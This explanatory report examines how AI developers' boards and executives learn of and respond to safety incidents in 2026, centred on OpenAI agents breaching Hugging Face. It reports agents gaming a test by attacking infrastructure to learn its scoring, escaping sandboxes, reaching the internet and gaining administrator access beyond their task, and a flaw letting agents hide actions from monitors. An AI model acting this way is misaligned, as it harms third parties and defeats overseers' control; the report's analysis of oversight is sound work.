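On 25 July, a month before OpenAI published its full account, Reuters reported that the company had discovered the breach late. OpenAI replied that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when Reuters asked. Its own report later confirmed the late discovery. According to Forlini's summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The two accounts differ on two dates, though neither difference changes the overall picture. Reuters's sources dated the agents' first escape attempt to around 9 July, but OpenAI's report has them back on the internet a day earlier. The sources also dated the companies' first contact about the hack to around 20 July, three days after OpenAI made an enquiry as a customer.

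The timeline could reasonably start before 26 May. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on 13 May, 68 days before containment. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack by catching this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, although researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond what the company had described. Nobody found evidence of a breach in May, and we can only guess whether an investigation then would have led OpenAI to change its training.

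OpenAI is almost the only source for the decisions made inside the company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and took no payment apart from free use of its models, but their agreement covered the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. Hugging Face's records independently support the dates of the attack, but they cannot show who knew what at OpenAI in May and June. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, and told Fox Business (*OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*) that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

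### A security failure or a loss of control?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to calling the agents "rogue". Common Dreams reports her view that people are mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy in a system that was doing its assigned task with the access it had been given. She adds that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. On this reading, OpenAI told models to hack, removed their safeguards and failed to secure the sandbox.

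Some of the evidence supports her. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and the investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal set-up, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The risk in a hacking test is therefore a poor guide to the risk to an ordinary ChatGPT user.

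But the behaviour had begun in May on tasks unrelated to hacking, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Many agents also reasoned that the attack was outside their assigned task, then joined it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, whom Common Dreams also quotes, accepts that the model was pursuing a good exam result. He finds this alarming because no person had to misuse the system for it to cause harm. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot".

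The disagreement matters in practice because the label affects who receives the warning and what they do about it. OpenAI treated the 5 July incident as a security problem, and its fix lasted about two days. Khlaaf could fairly answer that this was just poor security. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outside network access from these test environments. It could have done so two weeks earlier without settling whether anyone had lost control.

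## What do boards know, and when do they learn it?

In the published accounts of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's directors appear only afterwards, when a board committee reviewed the investigation. Directors can't deliberate about a problem until they know it exists, and executives usually know first. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. It is especially awkward for a board because it has to judge the work of the same people who supply its information.

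### How a warning loses time on the way up

The 45-day average wait for a quarterly board meeting is usually an underestimate, because directors get their papers days before they meet. If the papers go out ten days ahead, a test result that arrives nine days before the meeting misses them and may have to wait for the next set. If late results do wait, the average rises to 55 days.

Suppose the directors read the result, can't judge it, and ask for independent advice by the following meeting. Serious deliberation then starts 145 days after the event. By that time, a capability that doubles every four months will have grown by a factor of 2.3.

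An emergency meeting would avoid most of this delay, but someone who knows about the problem has to ask for one. An executive who honestly believes that staff have the problem under control won't ask. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue, they had no obvious reason to alert a director.

Technical evidence also loses meaning as people summarise it. A director may hear that a model "passed" its safety tests, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, how many attempts the model had, and whether it could tell it was being tested. A director who doesn't know to ask about these things can be badly informed even after reading all the board papers.

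### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three members worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

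Toner said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, each incident might have had an innocent explanation, but the four directors eventually concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

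The ChatGPT example is less damning than it sounds. OpenAI released it as a research preview, using a model closely related to ones developers already had, and few people at the company expected it to become so popular. But the example also shows why directors can't rely on executives to tell them about everything important, because executives report what seems important at the time, and the ChatGPT launch apparently didn't seem important to them.

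Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. According to OpenAI's published summary, the directors had acted within their discretion but without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. The summary also said that his conduct did not require his removal.

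These findings conflict with Toner's account less than they seem to. Directors can't oversee safety properly if they can't believe the chief executive, even when no particular product worries them. OpenAI has not released the full review, so outsiders can't compare its evidence with her examples.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, has sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In a deposition for the lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at their request. In it, he accused Altman of persistently lying and setting his executives against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

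Sutskever, a director, also testified that he had considered the removal of Altman, the chief executive, for at least a year before the board acted, and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. More frequent meetings would not have helped, because Sutskever was already at the meetings.

The secrecy also made the evidence harder to check. Much of Sutskever's evidence came from one colleague, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and he admitted he had not checked some of the allegations with the people they concerned. Checking would have taken longer and might have alerted Altman. A board that suspects its main source of information will often have to choose between acting on weak evidence and giving warning of its investigation.

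The dismissal took effect immediately but lasted less than five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes pressure from venture capitalists, staff with valuable equity in OpenAI, and Microsoft, its main investor. Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

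By then, the directors had the information advantage. They had spent weeks considering their evidence, while employees and investors had only a short public statement. The directors' case might have failed even if they had shared their evidence, but without it, the people whose cooperation they needed had little reason to trust them.

### OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). He was therefore helping to oversee safety work he was responsible for. He left the committee that September (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, now chairs it. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and can stop a release.

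Under arrangements OpenAI announced in September 2024, its leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. So the committee still gets much of its information from the people it oversees, although its members may be better able to question what they hear. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that the prospect of profit may dazzle them. She also says outsiders can't easily tell how well such a company is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

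Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, adding to their technical expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government. A director who can read a test report and spot a missing experiment might let the board skip a round of outside advice, which took 90 days in the earlier calculation. Christiano also attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can compare what each board hears.

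He also has a conflict of interest because he is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The restriction applies to his government work, so he can still examine OpenAI's evaluations as a director. Much of the burden therefore falls on CAISI, which loses his help with evaluations of every company's models. If CAISI received a warning about OpenAI, someone else there would have to handle it. The announcement does not place a similar limit on his work for OpenAI, such as on questions about competitors whose models he may have assessed for the government.

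Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining. He wants outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, his appointment is a reason for some optimism, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's board now learns of problems sooner.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic has a second body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special share that lets it appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance its public mission against stockholders' financial interests when decisions have effects far beyond Anthropic.

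The trustees are even further from the research than the directors are. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, came out on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees exert influence mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) reports that they also have no direct power under the S-1 to dismiss the chief executive. If they lost confidence in him, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, then wait for the directors to act.

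The delay from that extra step makes a rash dismissal less likely, but it would slow a justified one just as much. Shortly after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel assured investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that she thought it could.

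The trust also had less control in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investors' representative. If the board split evenly, the chief executive had the deciding vote. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what information the company owes the trustees, or how soon.

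The S-1 also discloses that the board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated industry well, and Liddell has long experience of government and large companies, but neither is an AI researcher. With only two members, the committee depends heavily on how much time each can give it.

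Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei is both Anthropic's president and the chair of its full board. Chairs normally have a large say in what a board discusses. An executive who chairs the board may be the first to hear of an urgent problem and can bring it to the directors within hours. She can also leave a problem off the agenda if she thinks it is minor. The company's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so ordinary shareholders have little chance of changing this arrangement.

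Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to make decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right about speed, because the trust can choose directors who will ask good questions, but nothing in its published powers helps a particular warning reach them.

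### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each also promised to designate an independent board committee to receive reports from both and make sure the problems they find are fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text.

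These reports help directors most if the auditor sends them directly to the committee, because the chief executive then no longer controls everything the directors hear. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, so the auditor's reports are probably the bigger change for them. A committee also has better grounds for a quick decision when executives and an auditor give it the same account.

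However, the accord is voluntary, and its four commitments set no deadline for a report to reach the committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company could meet the commitments with an annual audit. A problem would then wait six months on average for the auditor to look at it, unless internal staff reported it first.

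Toner raised a related concern on the morning of the signing, saying in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that auditors who work on a voluntary basis are "a little bit at the mercy of the company". She wants the government to at least certify them, and the law to protect their access to internal documents. Without that protection, auditors might not know what the company had left out, which is the problem she described at OpenAI.

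### The legal duty to monitor

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, have a legal duty to monitor, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 court decision about a healthcare company of that name. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore the risks it reveals. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, so an honest mistake or a poor decision is not enough.

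Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, is a leading example of a company without a system for reporting safety problems to its board. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about the subject. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed shareholders to sue the directors, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

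The second kind of breach depends on red flags, which are signs of serious wrongdoing or legal violations that reach the directors. In a case about Boeing's 737 MAX, a court held that the first of the aircraft's two fatal crashes was a red flag the board should have heeded. A worrying email that stays with middle managers doesn't count in the same way, because directors can't knowingly ignore something they never saw. The first requirement exists partly to stop a board from protecting itself by staying ignorant.

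AI safety is very likely mission critical for a frontier developer. Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In the OpenAI breach, a team saw agents on the internet in late May, but this was not a red flag for directors if nobody told the board. OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its agents had broken into another company's servers probably was one, once the board heard about it. A similar breach after that would be harder to defend.

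But courts rarely hold directors liable for failing to monitor business risks when the company itself has acted legally. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a huge cyberattack, even though the full board had apparently not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge found no bad faith, partly because the company had not broken any law on cybersecurity.

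Whether a developer's safety failure also breaks the law is therefore crucial. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law. This should make it easier to bring a claim if directors knew about the violation.

Even then, the duty can't speed up any particular decision. The Boeing ruling came almost three years after the first crash, and the Blue Bell ruling four years after the deaths. The prospect of a lawsuit can encourage directors to set up reporting systems in advance, but the courts have not said how fast these systems must work.

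### Direct lines and their limits

One remedy is to let safety staff take concerns to directors without going through their managers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation.

SB 53 created part of such a channel. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director who is the subject of a report doesn't receive it. The rule reduces executives' control over what directors hear, but a company could comply and still take up to three months to show directors a report.

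The main argument against direct lines is that they could overload the board. In a rough model, staff raise 100 warnings a quarter, two of them serious. Each manager on the way up passes on 80 per cent of the serious warnings and 30 per cent of the others. The committee has time to examine ten, and picks them at random if it receives more.

| Managers between staff and committee | Warnings that arrive | Serious ones among them | Serious ones the committee examines |
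|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 31 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |

In this model, four managers lose more than half of the serious warnings. Removing two of them helps a lot, but removing all four is worse than leaving them in place, because the committee then spends nearly all its time on false alarms. The numbers are invented, and real managers are not independent filters. A manager may be most reluctant to pass on a warning about his own project, which might be the one the board most needs to see.

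The committee could avoid much of this trade-off by having its own advisers. If one technically skilled adviser could pick out the serious warnings from the 31 that arrive through a single manager, the committee would examine 1.6 serious warnings and still have time for others. The adviser would need access to the original test results, not just summaries, and some protection from dismissal by the executives whose work is being examined.

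Some events are too urgent to wait in a queue. A company could require staff to tell the committee the same day if an agent reaches the internet without permission or gains administrator access, whatever their managers think. OpenAI's agents had done both by 26 June. Under such a rule, directors would have learned of the problem more than two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, provided that the staff who saw the behaviour recognised it.

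## Who can order a pause in training or stop a release?

A same-day warning to directors shortens the delay only if someone who hears it has the power to stop the activity. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that power lies mostly with the chief executive and other senior managers. Boards can often intervene, but the published rules seldom require managers to wait for the board.

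The effect of a slow board depends on whether the company needs its approval to go ahead. Most safety frameworks let the company proceed unless the board objects, so a slow board doesn't delay the product but may not act in time to prevent harm. If the company has to wait for approval, a slow board delays the product, and the risk doesn't change while the company waits.

### The written rules

The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from their 2025 frameworks, and later versions may divide authority differently. "Not stated" means the framework does not name a person or body. In those cases the chief executive presumably decides, as in any company.

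| Company | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Who can overrule | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides; development must halt at the "Critical" level until the company has specified safeguards | Same people, for major new agents | Same people | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The committee, which can demand reports |
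| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Same people | Same people | Board and Trust must approve in one special case | Board and Trust, promptly after the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | A company governance body reviews the safety case for some large-scale uses | A company governance body must find the safety case adequate | Not stated | Governments, in some serious cases, as an aim |
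| Meta | Development stops at the "critical" risk level; unnamed senior managers decide | Only a small group of experts keeps access at that level | No release at "high" risk or above; unnamed senior managers decide | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Law enforcement, if a serious threat is imminent |

xAI's framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and provides for a temporary shutdown if leaving a system running would make a catastrophe much more likely, but it doesn't name anyone who can order the shutdown. Meta has clearer stopping rules, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so its directors could hardly overrule him for long.

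### OpenAI's chain of command

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and may decide without hearing from the group, because the framework expressly denies it the power to "filibuster". If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can fast-track its review while its chair arranges an immediate response with the leaders.

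This arrangement should keep deliberation short. But the person best placed to stop a project is also responsible for its commercial success, so the board's power to intervene matters.

OpenAI (2025) described the board's Safety and Security Committee as able to delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns. Later, in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee part of the terms on which they allowed OpenAI to restructure. Under the Delaware terms, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the release is within the company's own risk thresholds. It can also oversee how OpenAI develops models, but the terms mention halting only releases. The full board has broader power under the framework because it can reverse any decision and impose a different one.

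None of these documents requires the committee to approve each release beforehand, so a release goes ahead unless the committee learns of it in time and intervenes. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told the Associated Press soon after the agreements that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release.

Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

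OpenAI's self-improvement threshold could take effect very late. The company reaches it by either having an AI research scientist better than any human, or making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and keeping this up for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations of models before it had to stop under the second criterion.

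OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It provides for approval of "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't name the person who approves. For European purposes, it gives oversight to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the changes that introduced this clause. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment"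 because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer joint authority over development and deployment. The officer, a member of staff, carries out the policy, approves decisions based on the company's risk assessments and interprets any unclear text. Employees can report violations to the officer or another executive, but a report about the officer must go to at least one director. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

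Every three to six months, the two of them approve a Risk Report and settle any plans that depend on it. They then send the report, their decisions and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies normally learn of a decision after it has been made.

The one exception concerns the argument that Anthropic's models are acceptable because they add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. That gives the trustees a veto, but the officer interprets the policy and so could strongly influence whether the argument's role counts as "major".

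Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. The promise was never quite an automatic stop. An earlier version allowed for cases where Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, and committed it to reducing the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

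In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

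This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That may well be the most dangerous case, and it is quite likely, since the leader on Epoch AI's index has typically changed about every seven weeks. Even when the first commitment applies, a competitor's progress can end the delay before Anthropic has solved the safety problem.

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. It also found that long lists of required safeguards for future models were too rigid. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, even when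 the policy doesn't require it.

When the new version came out, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment to set off an alarm. The change probably also slows deliberation. Under the old promise, executives had to decide whether a model was dangerous and whether the safeguards were adequate. To know whether the new promise obliges them to delay, they also have to judge how close their competitors are and how good those competitors' safeguards are, which companies largely keep secret.

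Anthropic has a good argument against promising to stop for years regardless of what anyone else does. The argument is less convincing against promising to stop for a few weeks, because the company would rarely lose its place among the leaders by pausing so briefly.

The rules can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The board has to approve each change and consult the Trust. The July version clarified that the research threshold applies only if overall progress accelerates. If AI speeds up research enormously but other causes slow it equally, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed. This may be a sensible definition of runaway progress, but it means a company could rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering the rule.

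### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. The known cases show how fast developers can act, but outsiders learned little about who made the decisions.

| Pause or delay | Trigger | Who decided | Time from trigger to pause | Restart and who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models in research clusters running code or using internet-capable tools, July | The breach of Hugging Face | Not public | "Immediately", by OpenAI's account | Job by job; approver not public |
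| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The breach, and concern about Astra | Not public; Altman explained it | Start date not public | Before 18 August; approver not public |
| OpenAI: restrictions on Astra, 7 August | Test results from the previous few days | Not public | About a day after the company reached its conclusion | In stages; approver not public |
| OpenAI: hold on its largest training run | Same concerns | Not public | Start date not public | 28 August; approver not public |
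| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | Not public | Same day, by OpenAI's count | 1 October; approver not public |
| OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Not public | Not public | No restart known |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Followed breaches by its models during tests | Not public | Not public | Training environments after several weeks; approver not public |
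| Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not public; Zuckerberg disclosed it | Not public | Not public |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI explained that after a few days of tests on Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. It restricted the work and told the public within about a day. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Executives can evidently decide quickly when they see a clear test result and want to act on it.

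It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold, but that some training and testing continued because they met stricter security requirements. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level only on 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards good enough for release.

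Read literally, the rule may never have required a complete halt. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI has treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. If it did the same with Astra, the rule applied from 7 August, and whether it required a halt depends on whether the stricter requirements already amounted to a Critical standard. Only OpenAI could judge that. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 18 August it was still planning the rewrite, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

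The longer hold covered OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the restart date, after new safety and security requirements took effect. That was 39 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach and 21 days after the Astra restrictions. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. According to EdexLive, Sam Altman linked the August measures to a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace the company's ability to keep models safe, but his public explanation doesn't prove that he made the decision.

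On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in the title run from the date of the incident, so the wider pause may have been a few days shorter.

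During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found before ending the pause. It reported no route that agents could easily have used without its monitors detecting them.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought that training was still on hold. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to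 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Much less is known about the other cases. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. On 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments for several weeks. If the delay is measured from the April tests, most of it was probably the time taken to detect the break-ins. In mid-September, Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

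There is no public record of a board or committee ordering the pause in any of these cases. One may have been involved in private, and managers who expect a veto may act before it is used. But the evidence so far fits the written rules, under which executives act first and directors review their decisions.

The published frameworks contain much less about restarting than about pausing. This is a serious gap, because when a restart is being considered, managers are under pressure to make up lost time and the repair may be incomplete. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within a day or so. Requiring the board committee to approve a restart would add some delay, but the activity would stay on hold while the committee deliberated, so the delay would cost money without reducing safety.

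OpenAI has since given more junior staff part of this authority. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles a default stop, a rule that activity halts when a trigger is met and restarts only on approval. In its description, OpenAI doesn't name anyone who must approve the restart.

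### Why it costs more to pause alone

Any pause leaves expensive computers and researchers partly idle. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors. Suppose a developer is seven weeks ahead of its nearest competitor and all its progress stops during a pause. An 11-day pause would use up less than a quarter of the lead, and a 39-day pause would use up about four-fifths. If both companies paused for the same length of time, the lead would not change.

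Companies can have an incentive not to pause even when everyone would gain from a pause. In an invented example with two companies, each pause makes a shared disaster less likely, which is worth 3 units to each company. If only one company pauses, the other gains 5 units by overtaking it, and the company that paused loses 5. The table shows the result for the first company.

| | The other company continues | The other company pauses |
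|---|---|---|
| The first company continues | 0 | 8 |
| The first company pauses | −2 | 6 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get nothing, although each would get 6 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could solve it if each company could check that the other was keeping to it.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who announced the August measures, on the "incredible feeling of urgency" to make progress and to prepare for similar developments outside the company. At the same time, Altman called for the industry to coordinate on common safety standards.

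OpenAI paused alone anyway, and wrote of "great cost" and delays to research. Its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that just the computing for the breach investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The example leaves out benefits that only the pausing company receives, and these may explain why OpenAI accepted the costs. A company whose agents break into other people's servers faces lawsuits, lost customers and government investigations, so it has its own reasons to repair its systems. If such benefits were worth more than 2 units in the example, the company would gain from pausing even if its competitor continued. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and it used them largely to secure its own research environments. A company would have less reason to pause for many months for alignment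 research, because it would bear nearly all the cost while competitors shared most of the safety benefit.

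## How much time do safety tests get before a release?

A company that never pauses can still catch problems before a release if it gives testers enough time with the model. The executives who choose the release date largely determine how much time testers get.

### From months to days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

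OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster. This is partly convincing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Automation helps less with reading what a model did, working out why, and thinking of dangers that existing tests don't cover. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the work, so testers with a few days would probably have missed them.

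OpenAI also lets outsiders start testing early, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access gives testers time to learn how a model behaves and prepare their tools, but they still have to repeat the important tests on the final version because further training can change the model.

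METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, said it had relatively little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected higher scores with more effort and did not think capability tests before release were enough on their own. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

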